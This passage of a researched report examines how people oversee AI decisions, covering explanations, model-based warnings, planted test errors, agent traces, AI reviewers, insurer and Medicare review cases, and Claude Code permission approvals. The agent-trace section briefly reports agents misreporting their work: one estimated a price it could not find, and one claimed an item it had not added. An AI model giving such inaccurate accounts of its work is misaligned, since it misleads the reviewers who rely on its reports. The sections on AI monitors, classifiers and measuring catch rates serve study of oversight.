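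A later version of the paper, quoted in iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, concludes that the AI's recommendations improved the quality of decisions only when they came without explanations. Following the AI more often would help if it were usually right, but evaluators who read explanations were less likely to challenge it when it was wrong. Quality is harder to establish here than with heart sounds, though, because subjective criteria have no agreed right answers.

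Mouse-tracking data suggest a possible benefit. Evaluators who clicked more on the AI's recommendations to fail an entry on objective grounds also overrode them more often, particularly when the recommendations came with a rationale. Close reading may have exposed mistakes, or evaluators who already disagreed may have looked for something to object to.

Later experiments mostly found that explanations make people agree with the AI more without improving their judgment. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong advice they overrode fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, a change that could be due to chance. The paper warns against taking these results as evidence that explanations help people tell correct advice from wrong advice. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*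 (2026) also found that people relied on the AI somewhat more when it supplied a narrative, but their accuracy hardly changed, however persuasive the narrative was.

The clearest exception is *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which used questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. People who saw the AI's explanations recovered from 47.5% of its wrong answers, compared with 27.5% for those who saw only its answers. They also agreed with more of its correct answers (89.2% against 62.5%), so a change in how readily people objected can't explain both gains. Their overall accuracy was 72.5%, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only the answers.

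The same research found no such benefit on another task, where people caught 16.2% of the AI's errors when it explained itself and 37.5% when it gave only a probability of being right, according to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026). The differences between the conditions were not quite statistically significant (p = .055). SmarterArticles attributes the mixed results to whether readers can check an explanation. That fits the LSAT, where everything needed to test an argument is on the page, and the law students who could click through to quotations from court files.

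Reviewers may also avoid explanations they don't want to see. *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) reports an experiment in which people acted for a lender and used an AI's predictions of who would default. When explanations revealed that the AI penalised non-White or female borrowers, participants were more likely to override it. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. An explanation that would expose discrimination may therefore have no effect because reviewers choose not to see it.

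### Warnings from other models

An organisation can have other models rate an AI's answers and flag doubtful ones for reviewers, instead of asking the AI to justify its answers. If the flags are reliable, reviewers can check only the answers most likely to be wrong.

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, posted in June 2026, Qazi and colleagues tested whether nudges make physicians less likely to accept an LLM's mistakes. The 72 physicians, all with training in AI, assessed six written cases and could consult a ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation for each. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. A control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on medical benchmarks and, for each case, a confidence rating with a red, orange or green light.

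According to the trial's registration, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the system averages the three ratings. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, orange if it is above that but below 100%, and green only at 100%. Green lights should therefore be rare, which limits the risk of false reassurance.

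Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If that average covers all six cases and the whole gain came from the three with errors, the gain on those three was about 15 points.

The trial tested the benchmark figure and the lights together, so it can't show which of them helped. A simple reminder that ChatGPT makes mistakes might have produced much of the improvement, and giving one wouldn't require other models. Adding a group whose lights came on at random would help to test this.

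A bigger uncertainty is whether the lights would work on mistakes that nobody planted, which the trial didn't test. The lights depend on the rating models recognising an error, so they are most useful when different models fail on different cases. GPT-5.1 was both the adviser and one of the three raters, and it may be better at spotting an error that a researcher inserted into its advice than one that it produced itself and would produce again. Models from other companies should help, unless they make the same mistake.

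In an invented example, reviewers catch 40% of errors without lights, 70% of errors marked red and 20% of errors marked green. Without lights, they catch 200 of 500 errors. If the rating models mark 60% of the errors red, reviewers catch 210 of those 300 and 40 of the 200 marked green, a total of 250. But if the models share most of the adviser's mistakes and mark only 20% of the errors red, reviewers catch 70 of those 100 and 80 of the 400 marked green, a total of 150. With these numbers, the lights reduce the number of errors caught if the models mark less than 40% of the errors red.

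Agreement between models can also mislead when they have all read the same thing. *Stronger AI Can Make Human-AI Collab Worse* (Nour ITS, 2026) reports MIT research in which people mistook repeated evidence for an independent second opinion. If three models rate Ruth's denial from the summary that leaves out her old letter, they will probably all approve the denial, so at least one of them needs to read the original file.

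### Planted test errors

In airport baggage screening, software can insert the image of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag and then show the screener whether they caught it. An organisation could do the same with AI outputs by mixing deliberately wrong ones into reviewers' ordinary work. This would measure how often reviewers catch errors, and it might also keep them alert because errors would be less rare.

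There is a strong case for using planted errors to measure how many errors reviewers catch, provided there are enough of them. If physicians catch 40 out of 100, their true catch rate is probably between 31% and 50%. If one physician catches four out of ten, the range is 17% to 69%, which is too wide to judge that physician's performance.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that companies using AI monitors and human reviewers to oversee agents plant flaws in the agents' activity and measure the share that the whole process misses. According to the paper, less than 0.01% of agent activity reaches dedicated human safety review, so planting flaws only in the reviewers' queue would leave most of the process untested. If monitors flag 60% of planted flaws and reviewers catch 80% of those, the whole process catches only 48%. Companies would also measure how long each step takes,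 since a surge of flags could leave harmful actions unreviewed for longer.

The catch rate depends heavily on which errors the organisation plants. In the experiment in *Counting the Bandages*, an AI reviewer checking financial briefs caught 89% of planted figures that belonged to another company, which left a visible duplicate in the brief. It caught between 44% and 67% of each other kind of error. An insurer that plants only glaring mistakes will get an inflated catch rate. It would do better to reuse real mistakes, such as denials that patients overturned on appeal.

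The evidence that planted errors keep reviewers alert is weaker. Evans and colleagues roughly tripled the share of cancers in radiologists' work by adding mammograms, and the radiologists still missed almost a third of the added cancers. That study wasn't designed to improve attention, and immediate feedback like baggage screeners get might help. But a few planted errors a month seem unlikely to be enough. To raise the share of wrong outputs from 1% to 10%, an insurer would have to add 1,000 errors to every 10,000 real outputs. Even at 10%, people in one of the image-labelling experiments described earlier missed more than half of the targets.

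Planting errors also creates a new risk. The insurer must remove every planted denial before it takes effect, or it will refuse someone treatment in order to test a physician.

### Clearer records of what an agent did

An agent may take dozens of steps to produce one answer. Many agents come with a record, called a trace, of their plans, actions and screenshots, which should let a reviewer find the step that went wrong. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, February 2026) examines how well this works for Magentic-UI, a system whose agent uses a web browser. The paper reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm.

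In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks and checked its work with the standard trace. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and 10 of 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, which only three participants noticed. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the official website but decided, "I'm just gonna trust it."

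The researchers then made three kinds of summary by hand. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a short text cited screenshots, and a "specification" listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the citations and 65% with the specification. Each kind of summary was tested on different tasks, so these figures are only roughly comparable. Participants who accepted wrong answers often said the process looked reasonable. A flowchart can show a sensible plan without showing that the agent carried out one of the steps badly.

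For the final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added the specification to the trace and linked each requirement to the evidence. Every participant judged four answers with the plain trace and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong.

| | Plain trace | New trace |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average confidence (1 to 7) | 4.17 | 4.60 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |
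| Time taken when correctly rejecting a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |

The gain in accuracy was two judgements out of 48, from 35 correct to 37. The study is too small to rule out either a useful improvement or a slight decline. Confidence rose most when people accepted a wrong answer.

One likely cause is that the new trace put a green tick beside each requirement the agent reported meeting, even if the report was false. In the first study, one participant had read in the agent's log that it had added three items to a food order and believed it, but the basket contained only two. For such a task, a record of the basket taken from the shop's website would be better evidence than the agent's own account.

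The specification could have saved Ruth because it distinguishes a requirement that the evidence contradicts from one on which the agent found no information. "Requirement not met" sounds final, but a physician who saw "second failed drug: no information found" would have a reason to look through the scanned pages.

### AI reviewers

An organisation can also have a second AI check the first one's work. *Counting the Bandages* tested such a reviewer in October 2026. Claude Haiku 5.5 drafted briefs containing nine figures from company accounts, the researcher planted a wrong figure in some of them, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked the drafts against the accounts. Sonnet corrected 32% of the planted errors when it could look up one line, 48% with three lookups, and all of them with nine, which was enough to check every figure.

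The reviewer then chose how much to check. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours, so a full check was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of the drafts were wrong. It nearly always checked everything or nothing. When truthfully told that at least 10% of the drafts contained errors, it checked every figure.

In another test, 30% of the drafts were wrong, but the reviewer was told that only 3% were. It looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 9 of the 40 briefs went out with a wrong figure. None did when the reviewer knew the true error rate. By the time values in its instructions, the false figure saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but lost 135 minutes to missed errors. Telling the reviewer to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer described the 3% figure as unverified and then checked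 nothing.

The reviewer followed its instructions sensibly, since 3% is below the 4.5% at which checking is worthwhile, but the number it was given was the problem. A company could easily make the same mistake by copying a supplier's accuracy figure into the reviewer's instructions. The advertised 96% may have misled the physicians listening to heart sounds in a similar way. It would be safer to require a full check of important outputs and to estimate the error rate from a blind audit sample.

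This is a small experiment by one independent researcher with one reviewer model. Haiku made no mistakes of its own in 140 briefs, so the reviewer had only planted errors to find. In a comparison without planted errors, having Haiku draft and Sonnet review cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long as having Sonnet write the brief alone, and neither method let an error through.

The task also suited an AI reviewer unusually well, because every figure had an exact answer in the accounts. A second AI could help Ruth if it opened and read her scanned records, but it would confirm the denial if it had the same trouble with scans as the first. Even with a good AI reviewer, she would have no person who answers for the decision, so the AI is better suited to choosing cases for physicians to review than to replacing them.

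### Which remedies have the best evidence

The evidence is strongest for warnings from other models, which improved physicians' reasoning in a randomised trial where some of the advice was wrong. However, this is only one trial, and the researchers planted the errors in the advice.

Explanations that a reviewer can check rank second. In the LSAT experiment, accuracy and recovery from errors both improved greatly, and the court assistant's results are consistent with that. This ranking doesn't apply to explanations in general. Researchers have tested those more than any other remedy here, and have usually found that they increase agreement with the AI.

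AI reviewers rank third. They caught every planted error when they checked everything, but this was in only one experiment, on a task that was easy to verify. Clearer agent records rank fourth because they saved some time but did not clearly improve accuracy.

Planted errors rank fifth as a way of keeping reviewers alert, because the evidence for that use is indirect and not very encouraging. They are much more useful for measuring catch rates, and an organisation could use them to test the other remedies on its own staff. Judging first ranks last because the direct test found no benefit and a possible harm when the AI failed completely. The idea is still reasonable, and a version in which reviewers can't simply switch to the AI's answer may work.

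## Time, authority and incentives of reviewers at work

Most of the experiments described so far gave reviewers a manageable number of cases and no reason to prefer a wrong answer. Reviewers at work may have thousands of cases, a manager who wants them to agree with the software, or an employer that earns more from one answer than from the other.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that a person must meet four conditions to effectively reduce an AI system's risks.

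- **Causal power:** the person can change what the system does or what follows from it. A broken stop button gives them only a "pseudo-option", and so does a workplace that ignores their objections by default.
- **Epistemic access:** the person knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose an action that would reduce it.
- **Self-control:** the person can decide on an action and carry it out. This takes attention as well as freedom, and someone watching a fleet of self-driving cars may find the job so dull that their mind wanders.
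- **Fitting intentions:** the person wants to reduce the risk, while giving proper weight to other people's interests.

Ruth's physician has causal power if overriding the recommendation stops the denial. The physician lacks epistemic access if the screen shows only the AI's summary, and may have little self-control left by the ninetieth case of the day. The physician's intentions may depend on what the insurer rewards.

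One feature of a job can affect several conditions. A reviewer who doesn't have time to read the file has less epistemic access, and can lose causal power if the chance to override passes too quickly. Requiring reviewers to explain their decisions may keep them attentive, but if they have to file a report only when they override the system, they may approve outputs they doubt. Sterz and colleagues also mention reviewers in badly designed jobs who override outputs just to feel needed. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that motivating, satisfying work could make fitting intentions more likely.

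Sterz and colleagues drew the four conditions from philosophy, psychology and law, and didn't test them in an experiment. The conditions require only "sufficient" power and knowledge, without specifying how much is enough in a given job. They are therefore more useful for explaining why a review failed than for predicting how many errors a reviewer will catch.

### Cigna and the 1.2-second review

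Cigna, a large American health insurer, uses a system called PxDx to check whether the diagnosis on a claim matches one it accepts for that test or procedure. In March 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors could reject mismatched claims in batches without opening the patients' files. According to company records that ProPublica obtained, the doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

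If those figures are right, the doctors could have stopped any of the rejections but had no time to learn whether they should. They had what Sterz and colleagues call causal power, but they lacked epistemic access.

Cigna replied that PxDx is simple sorting technology, not AI, and that it speeds up payment for routine tests. It also pointed out that the reviews happen after treatment, so they don't deny anyone care. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that patients went untreated, although some may have received a bill. Cigna's reply doesn't address the charge that doctors signed decisions they hadn't examined. A doctor may have little to add when a claim fails a simple comparison of codes, but then it would be more honest to call the rejection automatic and make it easy to contest.

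Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025, the judge dismissed some of their claims and let others proceed. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiffs' allegations are true and decides whether they would support a legal claim, so the judge made no finding about how Cigna's doctors worked.

### UnitedHealth and predicted lengths of stay

nH Predict, a tool from the UnitedHealth subsidiary naviHealth, estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. In November 2023, families of patients in UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plans, which are private alternatives to the US government's own Medicare insurance, sued the company, alleging that it used the predictions to end payment while patients still needed care, against their doctors' advice. They also allege that the tool has a 90% error rate,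 but they infer this from how often denials were overturned among the few patients who appealed, which doesn't measure the tool's error rate.

The health news outlet STAT reported the same month that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length, and that employees who missed the target risked losing their jobs. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to the average across an employee's patients, an employee who allowed one patient an extra day would have to shorten another's stay.

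A target like this could make review ineffective even if employees had the whole file, plenty of time and permission to disagree. An employee who knew that a patient needed another week could still have a strong personal reason to keep quiet.

UnitedHealth says that physicians, not nH Predict, make coverage decisions, by applying Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. It describes the tool as a guide to the care a patient may need. Evidence of how often staff departed from the tool's predictions, and what happened to those who did, would help test this defence.

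In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed five of the families' seven claims, largely because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws they relied on. The two surviving claims, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith, are based on plan documents in which UnitedHealth told patients that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. The case therefore depends partly on whether those people actually made the decisions, which the judge did not decide.

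### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Much more is public about WISeR, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model. Before WISeR, traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, rarely required doctors to get approval before treating a patient. Under WISeR, since 1 January 2026, doctors in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington have had two options for 13 kinds of service, such as epidural steroid injections for back pain. They can request prior authorisation to find out in advance whether Medicare will pay, or they can treat the patient first and have a reviewer examine the claim before payment.

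The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, assigned each state's reviews to a private technology company and encouraged the companies to use AI. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) schedules the pilot to run through 2031.

Medicare's existing regional contractors, which process claims, still formally approve or deny payment under WISeR. But the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress, points out in *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services* (2026) that these contractors have to follow the technology company's determination, so the pilot "effectively transfers decision-making authority" to the companies. The contractors' approval is a pseudo-option in Sterz and colleagues' sense.

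The human review that matters therefore takes place inside the technology companies. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* requires a suitably licensed clinician to review every refusal and confirm that the request doesn't meet Medicare's criteria. Doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like and can ask to discuss each resubmission with a clinician.

#### What a refusal is worth

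For each qualifying refusal, CMS pays the company a quality-adjusted share of the average amount Medicare spends on that service in the region. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that sued CMS for records about the pilot, says the share is up to 20% of the savings. Medicare reimburses its regional contractors for the cost of their reviews, and they gain nothing by refusing a request.

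The American Medical Association warned CMS that this arrangement could lead companies to refuse necessary care. CMS has several safeguards. A company loses its payment if the doctor succeeds on resubmission or appeal, and it can earn only one payment per patient for a given service, however many times the doctor asks. It also pays for handling resubmissions. CMS audits the companies' decisions, cuts payments for inaccurate or late ones, and can end a company's participation.

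How well these safeguards work depends on their size. According to a CMS reporting guide that EFF obtained through its lawsuit, low quality scores reduce payments by only 5–10% (Cohen, 2026, *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*).

Suppose a company's software proposes 1,000 refusals, 200 of them wrong, and the company earns $200 for each refusal that stands. If its clinicians review carefully and catch all 200, the company earns $160,000 from the other 800. If they sign everything and doctors later reverse 60 of the wrong refusals, the company is paid for 940. Even after a 10% quality penalty, it earns $169,200, or $9,200 more than with careful review. In this example, careless review is more profitable unless doctors reverse at least 112 of the 200 wrong refusals.

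The example leaves out the cost of resubmissions and the risk that CMS will remove the company, either of which could change the result. It also leaves out the cost of clinicians' time, which makes careful review look cheaper than it is. A clinician may have no bonus at stake and fully intend to be fair, but the company sets their caseload and gains little financially from giving them time to find a mistaken refusal.

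#### The warning letters

CMS sent letters to four of the six companies between January and March 2026 and released them in October because of EFF's lawsuit. The table summarises Hanson's account in the Newsweek article *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*.

| Company and state | CMS's complaint | Company's written reply |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days | Took "full responsibility" and said it had resolved most causes |
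| Innovaccer, Ohio | Online portal still not working after an extended deadline | None in the release |
| Zyter, Arizona | No decision letters sent to doctors or patients | Blamed a compressed start and technical problems that "did not affect the clinical review process" |
| Virtix Health, Washington | Blank or incomplete decision letters, and questionable patterns of denials | None in the release |

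Most of the complaints concern delay and paperwork, which could support the companies' explanation that they had a rushed start. Only the letter to Virtix questions the decisions themselves. CMS later required Virtix to submit a corrective action plan, but the reason was that it had missed the 72-hour limit on decisions, according to Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026).

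Delay can still make reviews worse. A company that is hundreds of cases behind has a reason to hurry its clinicians, and a doctor who receives a blank letter doesn't know what evidence to send next.

Innovaccer's preparations led to the opposite problem. About a month before the launch, the company told CMS that its software wasn't fully working or tested, and that it would automatically approve every request until the software was ready. It said this was the only option because CMS had decided not to delay the start. Under such a policy, the approval rate would be 100% without anyone reviewing a request.

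#### Denials, delays and missing requests

The figures on denials are incomplete. According to EFF, two of the companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and Virtix refused more than it approved. These figures don't establish that the refusals were wrong, because CMS chose services it considered prone to fraud and overuse, and an accurate reviewer could refuse a high share of such requests.

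The pilot also seems to have reduced treatment. Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) reports on a study that compared health records from the six pilot states with those from the rest of the country. In the first half of 2026, patients in the pilot states received 15% fewer epidural steroid injections than expected and almost 20% fewer of the other targeted services. The gap narrowed after the first three months. Hannah Neprash, who led the study, said it doesn't yet show whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary.

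Some of the missing care may never have reached a reviewer. Doctors may stop requesting a treatment if asking takes too much work, and patients may give up. A clinician who reviews every refusal can't help patients who drop out before a decision is made. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes Bill Curry, an Oklahoma cattle farmer who had been getting spinal injections for several years. This year he spent ten hours on the road over two trips to get one. In an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals, approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that patients used to receive within about two weeks.

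#### What the records leave open

Hanson notes that the letters don't establish that patients lost medically necessary care. Doctors in Ohio told CMS that patients were in pain while they waited, but these doctors chose to answer a feedback survey, so their complaints can't show how common the problem was.

GAO also did not settle the question of accuracy. It found in May that the change of decision-maker, the new technology and the payment method could all affect which claims Medicare pays, but their actual effect was unclear. Its main conclusion was that CMS was legally required to submit the pilot to Congress before starting it. In July the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a resolution to repeal WISeR, and the pilot has continued.

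In a June letter to CMS, lawmakers asked for the number of requests each state's contractor had approved, refused and dismissed, and for figures on appeals and waiting times. In the version from the Office of Rep. DelBene (2026), they also ask for the most common reasons for dismissal. *31 House Democrats press CMS on Medicare prior authorization pilot*, from Becker's Payer Issues, reports that the lawmakers complained that CMS had not released comprehensive data and asked when it would share the findings of its first audit.

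To tell whether the clinicians' review works, CMS would need more than full answers to those questions. It would need to know what the AI recommended before the clinician saw the case, what the clinician decided, and how long the review took. It would also need a blind audit of a sample of both refusals and approvals, perhaps as part of its regular audits.

### Hiring managers and low scores

In the ICO's investigation of recruitment in the UK, the usual obstacle to human review was the number of applicants. Employers told the ICO that hiring managers reviewed applicants' scores and chose whom to take forward. But the ICO frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at low-scoring applicants' scores or answers, and employers couldn't consistently show how they had dealt with this risk when many people applied.

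These managers usually had the power to rescue a rejected applicant, and in the ICO's case study the applicant's answers were on the same system as the score, but the managers had no reason to look. Reading 400 applications for one job at five minutes each would take a manager more than 33 hours. The manager needs only one good employee and may find several good candidates in the first 30 applications. To the manager, the other 370 are hardly worth the time, even if the software has badly underrated some of them.

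Sterz and colleagues use a similar example to explain role conflict. A manager who has to choose the best candidates may also have to protect applicants from unfair treatment by the software, which can mean interviewing people who seem less suitable. Training didn't remove this conflict for the manager in the ICO's case study, who still only glanced at the red applications.

The ICO's standard requires a person who can really influence the decision before it takes effect, and who has the authority, discretion and competence to change it. Helping to design the scoring doesn't count, because that work finishes long before anyone applies. The ICO also expects employers to meet the standard for every applicant, not just those with high scores. An employer that finds this impractical can acknowledge that the software makes some of the decisions and give applicants the legal safeguards that then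 apply. The ICO cites a survey by the background-checking company Zinc in which 37% of 1,000 UK recruitment and personnel staff reported fully automated rejections.

A cheaper improvement would be to give a second person a random sample of low-scoring applications with the scores removed. With no vacancy to fill, that person would have no reason to stop after finding one good candidate.

### Approving an agent's actions

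A person using a software agent may have to approve dozens of small actions in an afternoon. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, can ask its user for permission before actions such as running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval.

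Users of the same product therefore scrutinize its plans but give its permission requests very little attention. A plan requires a single decision about what the user wants, usually at the start of the work. A permission request interrupts that work for approval of one technical step, which is nearly always harmless. Some rejected plans may contain no error, since people also change their minds when they see an idea written down.

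Many users have stopped answering the requests. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approves some commands in advance, and nearly all of those rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

#### A test with planted commands

Anthropic also measured a catch rate. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to work on coding tasks in a test environment. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what.

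Of the reviewers, 143 (13.6%) rejected the dangerous command. Reviewers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic classifier, which blocks risky actions, stopped 937 of the same commands (89%).

The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers blocked six that the classifier allowed. Together, they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone.

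This comparison probably makes people look worse than they are in their own projects, because a command in a test environment couldn't delete anything the testers cared about. It also covers only dangerous commands, so it gives no false override rate for either side, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic sells the product and had an interest in a favourable result, although the fall from 17% to 5% fits the loss of vigilance that researchers have found in other kinds of review.

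Anthropic made the automatic check the default for most individual and team users in August. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user. The developer Simon Willison accepts that the check is better than constant approval requests, but points out that it missed 11% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

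#### Interrupting instead of approving

People who stop approving every step may still be watching. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the company analysed how Claude Code's users behave as they gain experience. New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn is a stretch of work between the user's instructions.)

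Anthropic interprets this as experienced users changing strategy, letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That seems plausible, but the evidence is indirect. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. An interruption doesn't show that the user would have noticed a dangerous action. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks that need more correction, and people who distrusted it may have left before reaching 750 sessions.

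On Anthropic's programming interface, which other companies use to build agents, human involvement was also less common in more complex work. Humans were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical when there are many steps. Its figures rely on Claude's classification of the activity, and some companies may review the results later in ways that Anthropic can't see.

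Interviews with developers give a better idea of what this supervision involves. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers who use software agents at work. The developers restricted what an agent could do before it started, worked out a plan with it, watched it run, and checked the result. The first two steps happen before the agent produces any output, and approval records may leave them out. A developer who has barred an agent from the live database has less need to inspect each command.

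The same developers found it hard to review code that agents had written, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. That saves time, but code can pass its tests and still not work. Dhanorkar and colleagues conclude that developers aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight. Twelve of the 17 developers worked for the same company as the researchers. All were experienced programmers in well-resourced organisations, and less experienced people would probably have more trouble.

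### What a high approval rate means

An approval rate of 97%, like the 95% agreement between Spanish police officers and VioGén, could result from an accurate AI, from reviewers not checking its decisions, or both. If an insurer's AI is very accurate and the physicians have stopped checking it, patients will receive few wrong decisions for now but have no protection if the AI gets worse.

Rejections are not evidence that users are catching errors either, as Anthropic's figures show. If users caught 13.6% of dangerous commands in real work, as the testers did, and rejected nothing else, 22% of the agent's commands would have to be dangerous for rejections to reach 3% of all requests. That is hard to believe, so most rejections must have other causes, such as a user preferring a different method.

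An organisation can test the AI with a blind audit sample and the reviewers with planted errors to find out whether the AI is making good decisions or reviewers are failing to check them. Some records that organisations already keep can also help.

| Evidence | If reviewers are checking | If reviewers are not checking |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | They reject many | They approve nearly all |
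| Time per case | Longer for long or difficult files | Short and much the same for every file |
| Documents opened | The ones that could change the decision | The summary only |
| Overrides after the AI gets worse | They rise | They hardly change |
| Results when cases are assigned at random | Reviewers override at similar rates | Rates may reflect each reviewer's habits |

The records are weaker evidence than planted errors. A short review time can prove that nobody read the file, as with 1.2 seconds at Cigna, but a long one may only mean the reviewer left the file open while doing something else. Reviewers who know their employer counts opened documents may open them without reading. Similar override rates across reviewers could also mean they all have the same bad habit.

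The most useful test for WISeR would be to plant some wrong refusals in the clinicians' ordinary work. If the clinicians approved most of them, CMS would know that the required review was a formality, even if they had signed every real refusal.

### Who takes the blame

A reviewer who can't prevent an error may still be blamed for it. Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside.

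One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Early accounts concentrated on the operators' mistakes, but an indicator light had misled them. The light showed that the control system had signaled a valve to close, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed, when it was stuck open.

In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety operator was looking at a phone. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Federal investigators named the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the crash, but they also criticised Uber for supervising its operators poorly and for failing to guard against the complacency that such a monotonous job encourages. Uber had earlier cut the number of people in each test car from two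 to one.

In the framework by Sterz and colleagues, people are morally responsible for an outcome only if they had causal power, epistemic access and self-control, which helps to separate fair blame from unfair blame. Reviewers who had no time to open a file were not fully responsible for missing what was in it. They may still bear some responsibility for signing as though they had read it, particularly if they could have refused. Responsibility can also be shared, and a manager who set the pace had more power to prevent the error than any one reviewer.

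People seem to notice when they have no real say in a decision. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker link between their own actions and the crash. That view may be accurate, but it could also make a reviewer less careful, because someone who believes their answer changes nothing has little reason to look for mistakes.

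The patient, applicant or court sees only that a qualified person approved the decision. In WISeR, a refusal depends on a licensed clinician's review, while the company earns the payment, chooses the software and sets the caseload. If an investigation found that thousands of refusals were wrong, the clinicians would be the easiest people to identify. An organisation can assign blame more fairly by recording the working conditions with each approval, including how many cases the reviewer had that day, which documents the screen displayed and who set the target.

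## Appeals by the people affected

When a reviewer approves a wrong decision, the person it affects may be the only one left who can catch the mistake. That person can start a review by appealing, so Ruth doesn't have to wait for a routing rule to select her case. She can also add evidence, such as a note from her doctor, and someone who had no part in the first decision may review her case.

But most appeals correct only one kind of mistake. Patients contest denials, and nobody appeals against a treatment that the insurer wrongly approved.

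### The steps of an appeal

Ruth first needs a notice of the denial and of her right to challenge it. She also needs a reason more specific than "not medically necessary", such as "we found evidence that one cheaper drug failed, and your plan requires two", so that she knows exactly what to send. She then has to act before a deadline, while she is ill.

The first stage of an appeal is usually a reconsideration by the organisation that made the decision, and this can discourage people from going further. *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026) describes compulsory internal review as a known barrier to reaching an outside tribunal. Australia's benefits agency allows itself 49 days for this stage and sometimes takes much longer.

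The last step is review by an outside body. In Medicare Advantage, a case automatically goes to an independent reviewer if the insurer upholds its denial. Many other American patients have to request an outside review, which adds another point at which they may drop out.

### Medicare Advantage denials

According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), insurers denied 4.1 million of 52.8 million requests (7.7%) in full or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers reversed 80.7% of the appealed denials in full or in part.

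Of every 1,000 denials, about 885 ended without an appeal. Of the rest, insurers reversed 93 and upheld 22. The figures don't show why so few people appealed. Some may have accepted the denial or switched to another treatment, while others may have been too ill to appeal or may not have known they could.

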